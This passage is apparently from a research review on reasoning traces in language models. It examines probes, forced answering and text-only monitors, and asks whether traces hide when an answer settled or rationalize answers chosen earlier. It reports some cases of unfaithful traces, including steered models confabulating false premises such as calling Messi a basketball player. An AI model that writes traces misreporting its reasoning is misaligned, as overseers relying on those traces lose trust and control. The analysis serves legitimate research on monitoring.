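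They then trained a decision tree to detect such traces from three numbers: the highest confidence, the lowest confidence and the largest drop. When the models kept generating responses until the tree accepted one, which took about four attempts per question, the share of responses with entirely correct reasoning rose from 62.0% to 75.5%. None of the three numbers measures where in the trace the answer settled.

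### Failure signals in growing prefixes

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Language Models Fail* that reasoning fails in two ways. The model either commits to a wrong path early, which they call committed failure, or never settles on a path, which they call persistent uncertainty. They look for both in the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens, which are available even for some commercial models whose internals are hidden.

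For each trace, they took the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. They measured uncertainty at every token in five ways, such as how widely the probability was spread and how far the likeliest token was ahead of the next. The mean and maximum of each measure gave ten numbers, from which a simple classifier predicted whether the final answer would be wrong. They scored the classifier by PR-AUC, which rewards finding failures without raising false alarms. A random guesser's PR-AUC equals the failure rate, and a perfect classifier's is 1. They then compared each prefix with the whole trace:

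Δ(T) = PR-AUC from the first T tokens − PR-AUC from the full trace

If Δ is positive, the classifier predicts better from a prefix than from the full trace. The prefix that gives the best prediction then marks what Thoria and colleagues call the commitment point. They examined 23 combinations of model and question set, some of them split by difficulty, and classed 14 as committed and 9 as persistent. In one of the clearest cases, Gemma 4 31B on programming problems, the PR-AUC was 0.43 after 256 tokens and 0.37 for the full trace.

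This commitment point is defined as the place where predictions of failure work best, so it can't confirm that timing predicts failure. It is also a single point for a whole set of traces. To check whether traces that commit early fail more often, researchers would need a separate commitment time for each one.

The most striking statistical result also follows from the definitions. Thoria and colleagues report that Δ was positive in all 14 committed combinations, with p = 0.00006, the chance of 14 heads in 14 tosses of a fair coin. But a combination counted as committed only if its Δ was positive, so no other result was possible. Choosing the best of several prefixes also favours positive values, because some prefixes will do better than the full trace by chance. Even with this bias, the average gain was only 0.013.

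The classification is not clear-cut either. Qwen3.5-9B on GPQA Diamond counts as persistent, which should mean that no prefix does better than the full trace, but its PR-AUC was 0.30 after 400 tokens and 0.27 for the full trace. The difference was too uncertain to meet the criteria for a committed failure.

An early peak can occur without an early decision. Half of the classifier's inputs are averages over the prefix, so later tokens will dilute an informative passage near the start whether or not the model settled there. And if the classifier treats high uncertainty as a sign of failure, the failing traces are those in which the model was unsure early on, which is nearly the opposite of committing to a path.

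One of the framework's predictions goes beyond its definitions. If a committed model keeps repeating the same wrong answer, then checking whether several sampled answers agree should be a poor way to detect its errors. Thoria and colleagues sampled 15 answers per question from three models on GPQA Diamond. Agreement detected failures well in all three, with a PR-AUC of about 0.78, compared with about 0.42 for the uncertainty measures alone. Combining agreement with the uncertainty measures should have helped most for Gemma 4 31B, the only committed case, but it helped least there (by 0.026, compared with 0.035 and 0.045 for the two persistent cases). These differences are within the margin of error, so they neither support nor refute the framework.

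### Predicting the outcome after four tokens

Access to a model's activations can make predictions from the start of a trace much better. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, gave two models with 8 billion parameters 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems. After only four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe on the model's activations predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.59 for the best predictor based on token uncertainty and text length. Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, found that a probe can predict whether a chain of thought will succeed even before the model writes its first token.

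David takes the early signal as evidence that the model already encodes how well it will do. But after four tokens a model has hardly begun to reason, so the probe is mostly detecting the effect of the question itself. Difficulty alone is a strong predictor of whether the model answers correctly. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. Guessing "right" for every easy problem and "wrong" for every hard one would be correct 76.5% of the time, about the same as the probe's 76% after four tokens.

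The AUROC of this crude guess is also high. Of all the right answers, 72.6% came from easy problems, and of all the wrong ones, 82.0% came from hard problems, so

AUROC = (0.726 + 0.820) / 2 = 0.77

The probe's 0.84 is better than that, and it also worked within each group, with an AUROC of 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. Each group still mixes two levels of difficulty, so finer differences in difficulty may explain part of the probe's accuracy. David also cut every response off at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 traces reached that limit, so the probe may partly have predicted which problems would take too long to finish.

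The probe's success shows that the model's state after four tokens contains information about whether its final answer will be right, but not that the model has already settled on an answer. Similarly, a teacher can often predict that a pupil will get a problem wrong before the pupil has started on it.

It also helps explain why the content of an early state can predict errors when commitment time does not. A hidden state consists of thousands of numbers, and a probe can use anything in them that correlates with success, such as the question's topic, its difficulty or a likely answer. Commitment time is a single number, and opposite causes can produce the same value. A model may settle in its first sentence because it has learned either the correct answer or a common misconception. It may settle in its last sentence after working through a hard problem, or after failing to solve it and guessing.

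### When every answer settles at the first token

Timing can't predict whether an answer is wrong if right and wrong answers settle at the same point. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) studies this case in models that answer trivia questions in a few words. The paper defines "commitment" as the moment the model starts to write its answer, which for instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow instructions) is the first token. Because this is true of both right and wrong answers, timing has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, no better than chance.

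The probabilities at that token do differ. For each question, Yeom and colleagues listed the accepted forms of the right answer and added up the probabilities of the tokens that could begin them:

P(right answer) = Σ P(token), over all tokens that begin an accepted form

This sum separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94 in nine instruction-tuned models. Calculating it requires the right answer, so it can't detect errors in practice. Yeom and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden state before the first token. Once trained, the probes don't need the right answer, and they reached an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.87 on multiple-choice questions.

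Their main finding concerns hallucinations, by which they mean wrong answers of any kind. In many of them, the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2 under this measure. The smallest and largest models of each family gave these results on 3,000 questions:

| Model | Wrong answers | Right answer had at least 0.2 | Of these, first token did not fit the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 |
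| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 |

The larger models made fewer errors overall but more errors of this kind. The paper's subtitle says the models misfire "despite knowing the answer", but most of these cases don't establish that the model knew it. In roughly 80% of them, only the first token of the model's answer matched the right answer. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the probability of "Adam" is counted towards Adam Smith, although the model may already have settled on Adam Levine.

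The last column of the table gives the clearer cases, in which the model began with a token that fits no accepted answer. These make up 6% of the largest Qwen model's errors and 10% of the largest Llama model's. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. Three tokens that could begin it, "Saint", "St" and "C", together had about half of the probability. But the most likely of the three had only 0.24, so the model chose "Mos", which had 0.31 and begins a different answer.

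Such splitting matters mostly in smaller models and in base models, which have had no instruction tuning. In the largest instruction-tuned models, nearly all of the right answer's probability fell on one token, but a wrong token had more. In these clearer cases, the wrong token's average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, while it stayed near 0.3 in base models. Large instruction-tuned models are therefore more confident in their wrong choices, but they don't make them any earlier.

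### Seventy-two tests without a warning

Two papers by a single researcher appear to show that some errors give no internal warning at all. Ruddell (2026), in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, calls a model "governable" if a monitor can detect its errors before it commits to them and then correct them. The proposed warning signal is the ratio

ϱ = ‖a‖ / ‖v‖

where v is the velocity of the hidden state, meaning how fast and in what direction it changes, and a is its acceleration, the change in v. A high value means that the hidden state is abruptly changing course.

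Ruddell induced errors with misleading instructions. In one puzzle, the model had to start with 8, double it, subtract 4 and multiply by the number of steps taken so far, which gives 36. The misleading version redefined "step" and led the model to 48. In Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the signal rose at token 37 and the model committed to 48 at token 94, a warning of 57 tokens. In the other two models Ruddell could evaluate, the signal gave no warning.

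The 57 tokens come from a run in which the model always took the most probable token. When it sampled tokens at random, the signal appeared in only 17 of 50 runs. The signal also may not mark an error, since a model that answers 48 has followed the definition in its prompt. A conflict between the instructions and the model's usual way of counting could produce the same signal.

In *Structural Rigidity and the 57-Token Predictive Window* (2026), Ruddell tested nine prompts meant to elicit hallucinations, including one about the crew of a fictional Mars mission, with eight combinations of model and settings. None of the 72 tests produced a warning. Ruddell concludes that no instrument that measures internal geometry can detect this kind of failure.

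The design is too weak for that conclusion. Ruddell did not systematically record what the models wrote, so nobody knows how many of the 72 responses were hallucinations. Three of the prompts contained false premises, such as the myth that Einstein failed mathematics, and a model may have corrected them. Seven of the eight combinations also gave no advance warning on the arithmetic puzzle, so the lack of a warning on factual questions adds little evidence.

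That leaves nine runs of Phi-3-mini, one per prompt. Even if all nine were hallucinations, a signal that preceded a quarter of hallucinations would be missing from all nine about 8% of the time. The general claim also conflicts with the results of Yeom and colleagues, who used probes to find information about coming errors in hidden states before the first token. At most, the 72 tests show that one hand-designed signal, which had worked on arithmetic for one model under one setting, did not work on factual questions.

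## Whether settling before the text says so makes the reasoning unfaithful

Commitment time is a weak guide to wrong answers, but it may still reveal something about the trace. If a model has settled on option B and then writes several paragraphs weighing A, C and D, its reader could get a false picture of how it reached the answer. The argument runs as follows:

1. At some step of the trace, the model's answer is already fixed.
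2. The text after that step continues as if the answer were still open.
3. So the trace misreports how the model reached its answer.

Boppana and colleagues use the term "performative reasoning" for cases where a model is already strongly confident in an answer but keeps writing without revealing it. In a summary of the work, they say they don't mean to accuse models of deception. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right answer, so the trace only has to be useful to the model itself.

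### The gap between probe and monitor

Boppana and colleagues looked for performative reasoning by comparing attention probes and forced answering with a monitor that reads only the text. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, named the option the model seemed to be heading for, or gave "N/A". The team trained the probes on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and tested them on 528 other MMLU-Redux questions and 157 GPQA Diamond questions.

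On the MMLU questions, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the final answer correctly 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. Both the probe and forced answering were well above chance from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues express the difference as a performativity rate:

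rate = | average slope of probe accuracy − average slope of monitor accuracy |

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate compares how fast the two accuracies rise, so it doesn't measure the gap between them. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 1.00 over a trace and the monitor's from 0.30 to 1.00. The slopes are 0.20 and 0.70, so the rate is 0.50. If the monitor stayed 0.30 behind the probe throughout, the rate would be 0 despite the large gap. R1's rate of 0.012 on GPQA Diamond indicates little performative reasoning only because the methods also started at similar levels.

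The contrast between the two sets of questions is much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA Diamond is about half its rate on MMLU. The probes also transferred imperfectly to GPQA Diamond, averaging 68% accuracy for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS, and a weak probe can make a gap look small. But forced answering, which needs no training, gave nearly the same rate for R1, so R1's result probably isn't due to a weak probe.

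Smaller models trained on R1's outputs had smaller gaps on the MMLU questions, especially in the first half of the trace. Boppana and colleagues attribute both patterns to how hard a question is for the particular model, since a small model may have to work out an answer that R1 can recall. Scalena and colleagues found that when the forced answer settles depends more on the model family than on the question's difficulty.

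### Second thoughts in confident traces

A model that was only acting out its reasoning might write "wait" or "actually" just as often when it was sure of its answer as when it was unsure. To test this, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark each paragraph in which a model backtracked, had a realization or reconsidered something. They then separated the MMLU traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout from the rest.

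| Model | Confident traces | Turning points per step | Other traces | Turning points per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 | 0.020 | 307 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 124 | 0.053 | 390 | 0.096 |

Turning points were about half as frequent in the confident traces. That fits the view that they tend to reflect real uncertainty, but the paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. If R1's confident traces were as long as its others, they would contain about a quarter of all its turning points. They may well be shorter, but their rate per step is still nearly half that of the others, which is far from zero.

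Individual turning points also didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a 20% shift in the probe's confidence as otherwise. This pattern was absent on GPQA Diamond. GPT-OSS also reconsidered more often after a shift on MMLU (59% of windows, compared with 35%), but less often after one on GPQA Diamond. The results changed substantially with the size of the window and the threshold for a shift. Frequent reconsideration therefore suggests that the model was uncertain at some point in the trace, but it is a poor guide to when the model's answer changed.

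### Stopping at the probe's answer

The probes' confidence was well calibrated for R1, which means that predictions made with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time. Boppana and colleagues used this to stop a trace as soon as the probe was confident enough, and took the probe's prediction as the answer. The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond "with similar accuracy". The settings they describe in more detail give different figures:

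| Model and questions | Probe confidence required | Tokens saved | Share of full accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 95% | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 95% | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 80% | 50% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 95% | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA Diamond | 95% | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The abstract's 30% is close to the saving at 95% confidence, while the 80% presumably comes from a lower threshold on MMLU. At 95% confidence, R1 lost a net 3.3% of its right answers on MMLU. So even on these easier questions, either some of the text that the probe would have cut was still improving the answers, or the probe had predicted the model's answer wrongly.

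### Whether the answer was really fixed

In one of the paper's examples, a confident probe reading was wrong about the final answer. The question was what a line of code prints in Python 3. As R1 went through the options, the probe's confidence in option B, which would be right in Python 2, rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions and switched to option C, and the probe's prediction switched too. Boppana and colleagues rightly present this as genuine reasoning, but a researcher who had stopped at step 37 could have concluded that everything after the rise to 90% was performative.

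A probe may also detect something other than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that just before a model names an option, its activations must contain what it needs to write that name. They trained two probes on the same positions in each trace, right before the model first mentioned a wrong option and before it had mentioned the right one. One probe was trained to predict the next option the model would mention, and the other to predict its final answer.

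The option Qwen3.5-4B was about to mention was largely separate from its final answer. On a synthetic reasoning task, the probe for the next mention was right 96.6% of the time, but the probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, when guessing would give 18.6%. Han and colleagues also replaced the model's internal state before one mention with its state before a different one. The next mention switched to the option from the substituted state in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without any replacement.

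This objection carries less weight against the MMLU results. When Han and colleagues applied an attention probe like Boppana's to Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, it predicted the final answer far better than it predicted the next option the model would mention. It beat a constant guess by 40 percentage points even before the model had mentioned any option. The models, tasks and positions all differed between the two experiments, so the reason for the reversal is unknown. An earlier probe, on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, predicted the final answer with 29.4% accuracy a quarter of the way through the trace, barely better than the 26.7% from always guessing the most common letter, but it saw only 64 tokens at a time.

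As with Dalton's carry probes, successfully decoding information from a model doesn't show that the model uses it. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) ranks decodability among the weaker tests and interventions on the model's internal state among the strongest. In its experiments on code, a classifier could read the correct label from the model's reasoning almost perfectly, even though the quality of the generated output was zero.

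Forced answers can reflect unfinished work, as seems to have happened in another of Dalton's addition experiments. Asked for the answer alone, two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model got 99 and 98 of 100 sums right. But when Dalton interrupted their written reasoning two thirds of the way through, only 19% and 17% of the forced answers were right. Accuracy recovered to 89% and 95% by the end. On a separate set of longer sums, at most 18.8% of the trajectories were correct at the halfway point and stayed correct.

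The text could also lead the models away from a right answer they could give at the start. On ten of the sums, both versions could answer correctly without reasoning, but the earlier version had written a trace that ended in a wrong answer. When Dalton gave these traces to both versions, the earlier one repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the later one seven times. It is more natural to say that the models could produce the right answer but had not committed to it than to say that they had settled on it before writing and the text changed it.

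### Whether the text claims to be undecided

The gap between probe and monitor depends on how the monitor interprets the text. The monitor, Gemini, was instructed to treat discussion of the options as neutral and to answer "N/A" rather than guess too early. This kept Gemini from solving the question itself, but it also guaranteed a gap whenever R1 went through the options before endorsing one. R1's prompt encouraged this by asking for a step-by-step analysis followed by an answer.

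Some gap between when probes can predict the answer and when the text states it is also unavoidable. The probes could predict the final answer well above chance while the model was still processing the question, so even text that stated the answer immediately would come later.

In the most suspicious example, a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave option B over 90% confidence before R1 had written a word. R1 then wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. If the probe was right, the remark about recalling the term misdescribes R1's state. But most of the trace is about the four options, and R1's statements about them can be accurate whether or not it has already chosen one. In most such traces, the model seems to leave out its confidence rather than claim to be unsure.

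That omission still matters for anyone who monitors a model by reading its trace, because what the model is about to do may show in its activations long before it appears in the text. A monitor with access to a probe could notice it earlier.

### Step-by-step agreement in nine models

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared internal and written progress at every step, using nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems. For each step, they recorded two yes-or-no labels. One was whether the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and the other was whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far:

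timing agreement = share of steps at which the two labels match

The average was 61.9%. It ranged from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a set of planning problems, to 91.6% for a distilled version of R1 on MMLU-Pro. The type of problem mattered more than the model. Two unrelated labels could easily match half the time, so noise may account for some of the disagreement.

Part of that noise may come from the lens, which can register an answer only when the model is about to state it. In one problem, Qwen2.5-14B wrote out a derivation that ended in 16 while the lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00. In the next step, the model wrote that the minimum was therefore 16, and the probability rose to 1.00. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may detect the choice of a word rather than knowledge of the solution.

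The paper sorts 168,302 detected mismatches into five overlapping categories. The largest, "confabulated steps", contains 58.0% of them. The abstract describes these steps as text written after the answer had stabilized, but the actual rule is looser. It includes any mismatched step where the probability of the correct answer changes by less than 0.02, whether that probability is 0.90 or 0.01.

If the probability is low and the correct answer has already appeared in the text, the text is ahead of the lens, which is the opposite of performative reasoning. This seems to have been common on MMLU-Pro, where the answer typically appeared in the text before the lens detected it. Li and colleagues also report that 85.4% of confabulated steps came from traces in which the lens had not settled at least two steps ahead of the text. Only about 8% of all mismatches were confabulated steps from traces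 in which it had settled that early.

To check whether confabulated steps might be genuine verification, the team examined 314 traces that contained them. The model's answer never changed during such a step, which they take as evidence that the text was empty. But a step counts as confabulated only if the probability hardly moves during it. A step where the model found a mistake and changed its answer would have been classified differently, so the check was almost certain to give this result.

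### Early commitment to a wrong answer

The most serious limit of this method is that both labels depend on the correct answer. The method therefore cannot detect early commitment to a wrong one. Suppose that a trace has ten steps and the correct answer is C:

| What the model does | Lens favours C | C has appeared in the text | Timing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles on C at step 1, states it at step 10 | Steps 1–10 | Step 10 | 10% |
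| Settles on B at step 1, never mentions C | Never | Never | 100% |
| Settles on B at step 1, mentions and rejects C at step 3 | Never | Steps 3–10 | 20% |

In the middle row, the model chooses the wrong answer at once and writes nine more steps without revealing it, yet the method finds perfect agreement. In the last row, the method finds mostly mismatches, but only because the model mentioned the right answer in passing. Those steps would then count as confabulated because the probability stays low. The 61.9% figure therefore includes both real timing gaps and cases like these.

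Models can commit early to wrong answers. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined the mistakes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images and text, made on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In 33.8% of these errors, the model already favoured its wrong option halfway through the trace and at every later check. The paper gives no matching figure for right answers, so this doesn't show that early commitment makes errors more likely. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by following the model's own preference, which let them find early commitment in eight of ten wrong comparisons.

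A probe trained on the model's own final answers can detect these cases too. On 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, Han and colleagues' probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes the same way, but their performativity rates combine right and wrong answers, so it is unclear whether the gap is larger for one than for the other.

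### Cutting and replacing steps

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether confabulated steps contribute to the answer. In 2,088 traces where confabulation was the only kind of mismatch, they cut the text at a confabulated step and forced an answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away.

The choice of step favoured this result, because when a trace had several confabulated steps, the researchers chose the one where the correct answer had the highest probability. A forced answer at that point should be right more often than at other points, whether or not the remaining text contributed to the answer. Cutting at the confabulated step rather than at nearby steps helped by about 8 points on two sets of logic and tracking puzzles, but made no difference on MATH-500 or GPQA Diamond. Li and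 colleagues conclude that the model was still working out its answer on those harder problems.

In a second test, they kept the whole trace but replaced one confabulated step with a step from another problem. Across 1,733 traces, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Replacing a nearby or random step instead lowered it by about 2 points. This is better evidence that confabulated steps matter less than others, though the difference is small and a single step of any kind mattered little. The average also combines opposite effects, since replacing the confabulated step raised accuracy by 9.7 points on the tracking puzzles and lowered it by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems.

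The team also removed the answer word's direction from the activations to try to show that the signal itself affects the answer. In a distilled 32-billion-parameter version of R1, this changed whether the answer was right on 11 of 20 ProsQA problems. On GPQA Diamond, the change was at most 10% in any of the four models they tested. Some of the altered runs broke down into repeated fragments of the answer word, so the intervention may have damaged the model's ability to write the answer rather than reversed an earlier decision.

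### Agreement and the benefit of reasoning

Li and colleagues also report that timing agreement tends to be lower where reasoning helps more. They compared five models' accuracy with and without reasoning on all seven sets of problems. Across the 35 combinations of model and problem set, the correlation between timing agreement and the gain in accuracy from reasoning was −0.42 (p = 0.012). If this held generally, traces would be least informative about when the answer settled in the cases where the model depends on them most.

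The result depends almost entirely on ProsQA, where the models solved almost none of the problems without reasoning and over 94% with reasoning, and timing agreement was below 0.35. When Li and colleagues removed ProsQA, the correlation became +0.09 (p = 0.61). Even with ProsQA included, the rank correlation, which gives extreme values less influence, was −0.25 and not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

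Li and colleagues regard ProsQA as the clearest example of the trade-off, not as an outlier. But it also raises a doubt about the measure. If a model can't solve these problems without writing, it is odd that the lens shows the answer as settled near the start of the text. The model may do most of the reasoning in the first step it writes. Alternatively, the lens may be picking up a candidate that the model has not yet checked, since an answer can reach a probability of 0.3 without being the most probable one.

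### Text that checks, explains or calibrates

Text that a model writes after its answer is fixed could still accurately describe something the model is doing, such as checking the answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) looked at what eight reasoning models write after they first state a candidate answer. This text made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the problem set, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Most of it confirmed the first answer, but some of it corrected a mistake. A reading of the model's answer that stays flat is consistent with both a check that finds nothing wrong and filler.

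In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, many answers changed when the model continued past the end of its trace. At the end of a trace, they added an instruction to verify each step and let the model continue. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on 40 logical deduction problems rose from 27.5% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on PrOntoQA fell from 87.5% to 65.0%. Some of the gains on other problems may reflect formatting, since one model started at 0% on four-option questions, well below chance.

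The text may also serve to explain an answer the model has already settled on. A user who asks for a step-by-step solution still wants the steps in that case, and a teacher can write out a familiar proof without pretending to discover it. The timing therefore doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful.

A model may keep the same answer while becoming more or less sure of it. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) tested this by interrupting traces and asking the model for an answer and its confidence. The stated confidence of three reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as the trace went on, but models without reasoning training showed no such improvement. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, found that confidence changed more favourably on questions the model went on to get right than on those it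 got wrong.

Other studies found that more reasoning made calibration worse. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health, and larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that, on questions models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort, calibration error rose between low and high effort by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for a Claude model. Any increase in confidence makes calibration worse on questions a model always gets wrong, so this result can't show how reasoning affects calibration overall. But whether calibration improved or worsened, the reasoning text affected the models' confidence, which a record of the answer alone would miss.

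### When the answer settled and why

The best evidence for performative reasoning comes from R1 on MMLU, where probes and forced answers both predicted the final answer well before the monitor could. On many of those questions, the trace did not accurately show when the answer became available. It is reasonable to call the trace unfaithful about timing, but this doesn't mean that the reasons in it are false.

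The gap between when a model settles on an answer and when its text says so can be large when the reasoning is faithful and small when it isn't. The model that had memorized the factors of 391 would show a large gap if it took several sentences to present them, even though the reasons it gives are its real ones. The model that followed the teacher's remark would show almost no gap if it wrote "not prime" in its first sentence, even though its trace doesn't mention the teacher.

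The distinction matters for attempts to fix the problem through training. *Drop the Act* uses a probe to penalize text written after the model could already answer, and gives an example in which removing that text doesn't change the answer to a mathematics problem. Such training can save tokens and shorten the gap between when the model settles on an answer and when its text says so. But a model that omits the teacher's remark could avoid the penalty by stopping sooner, still without mentioning the remark.

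## Whether an answer held before reasoning begins means rationalization

Rationalization, or arguing for an answer chosen on other grounds, is a more serious charge against a trace than hiding when the answer settled. Much of the evidence for it comes from answers that researchers can read before the model has written any reasoning at all. Getting from such a reading to rationalization takes at least four premises:

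1. Researchers can decode the final answer before the trace begins.
2. What they decode is the model's own choice and not just a cue in the question.
3. That choice causes the final answer.
4. The trace could not have changed it.

### Reading the answer before the first word

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide evidence on each of these in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They asked five instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a social action is acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement follows from a short logic puzzle. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded each model's activations at the final colon.

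Their probe is the difference between two averages. One is the average activation over the training questions to which the model eventually answered "yes", and the other is the average for "no":

w = mean(h when the final answer is yes) − mean(h when the final answer is no)

score = cos(h, w)

A high score means the activations for a new question point towards "yes". Options A and B came in random order, so the probe could not succeed by learning which letter the model favours. The accuracies below are averages over the five models.

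| Task | AUROC of the probe | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Social questions | 0.993–0.998 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.688–0.878 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

The probes did best on the two tasks where reasoning barely affected accuracy, and worst on the logic puzzles, where reasoning helped most. If a model already had the right answer in a usable form before the trace, it could state that answer directly, and reasoning would add little. When reasoning raises accuracy a lot, the model must produce some of the information behind its final answer during the trace, and no probe can read that information beforehand.

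The results fit this explanation only loosely, though. Reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions as on the logic puzzles, yet the average AUROC was 0.91 for sports and 0.75 for logic. Across the five models, the logic puzzle results even show the opposite pattern. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and had the highest AUROC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. Guessing may partly explain this. Gemma 2 2B got only 62% of these puzzles right, and the team sampled its words with some randomness, so its answers may have varied in ways no probe could predict.

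Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used such early readings to save computation. They trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B and set a confidence threshold above which the probe had been right at least 90% of the time. If the probe passed the threshold on a new question, they took its prediction as the answer; otherwise, the model reasoned as usual. Across 27 sets of classification questions, this cut computation by 65% on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 points.

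Ashok and May found that the probe's misses did little harm, because they tended to fall on questions where the reasoned answer was wrong too. The probes were less accurate when the model wrote a longer response, and they did little better than chance at predicting whether an answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong. David and Afzal and colleagues had more success predicting correctness.

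### The model's choice or a cue in the question

A probe can predict a model's answer without detecting a decision. If a film review says "I loved it", a model that has understood the review will represent praise in its activations, and if the model's task is to classify reviews, a probe can predict the label from that representation. Several of Ashok and May's datasets ask for the sentiment, topic or toxicity of a text, so the same applies to them. Their probes could also predict whether a model would refuse a request, and were confident enough to make a prediction for 83% of a set of malicious and harmless prompts, but a probe that only recognized malice would also do well on this task.

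*Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to intervene in a situation. Before any reasoning, its probes could identify which of five types of intervention a situation called for with about 50% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. The paper attributes this mainly to the model's understanding of the input. For the decision itself, it therefore adds comparisons with predictions from the text alone and comparisons within families of similar situations.

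Cox and colleagues' results rule out one version of the objection, that the probe detects the correct answer instead of the model's. With reasoning, Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of the anachronism questions right, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.988. A probe for the correct answer would have failed on the questions the model got wrong. The probe could still be detecting whatever feature of a question misled the model, rather than a choice the model had made.

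Cox and colleagues suggest that the probes recover concepts such as plausibility, which determine the answer once the question is known, rather than anything like "my answer is A". When they applied the logit lens to the probes' directions, the top words tended to be general concepts such as "impossible", although many of the words for Gemma 2 2B had no obvious link to the task.

For some questions, separating the cue from the choice may be pointless. One of the anachronism questions describes someone speaking into an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A model that detects the anachronism has the cue, the answer and the reason for it all at once. If the trace then cites the iPhone, it accurately describes what the model detected.

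### Pushing the model towards the other answer

To find out whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations at every token the model wrote:

h′ = h + α·w

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The team took questions the model had answered correctly, pushed it towards the wrong answer with increasing strength, and counted how many answers flipped. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to the probe's direction, w. A strong push in any direction can disrupt a model's reasoning until it is guessing between the two options, which would flip about half its answers. The random pushes levelled off at around 50% of answers flipped. Pushes along w flipped more, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models.

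GPT-5-mini then classified the traces in which a push had led to a wrong answer. The paper calls it confabulation when a false premise supports the new answer. For example, one model justified its new verdict on a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi by writing that Messi is a basketball player. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, another model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest.

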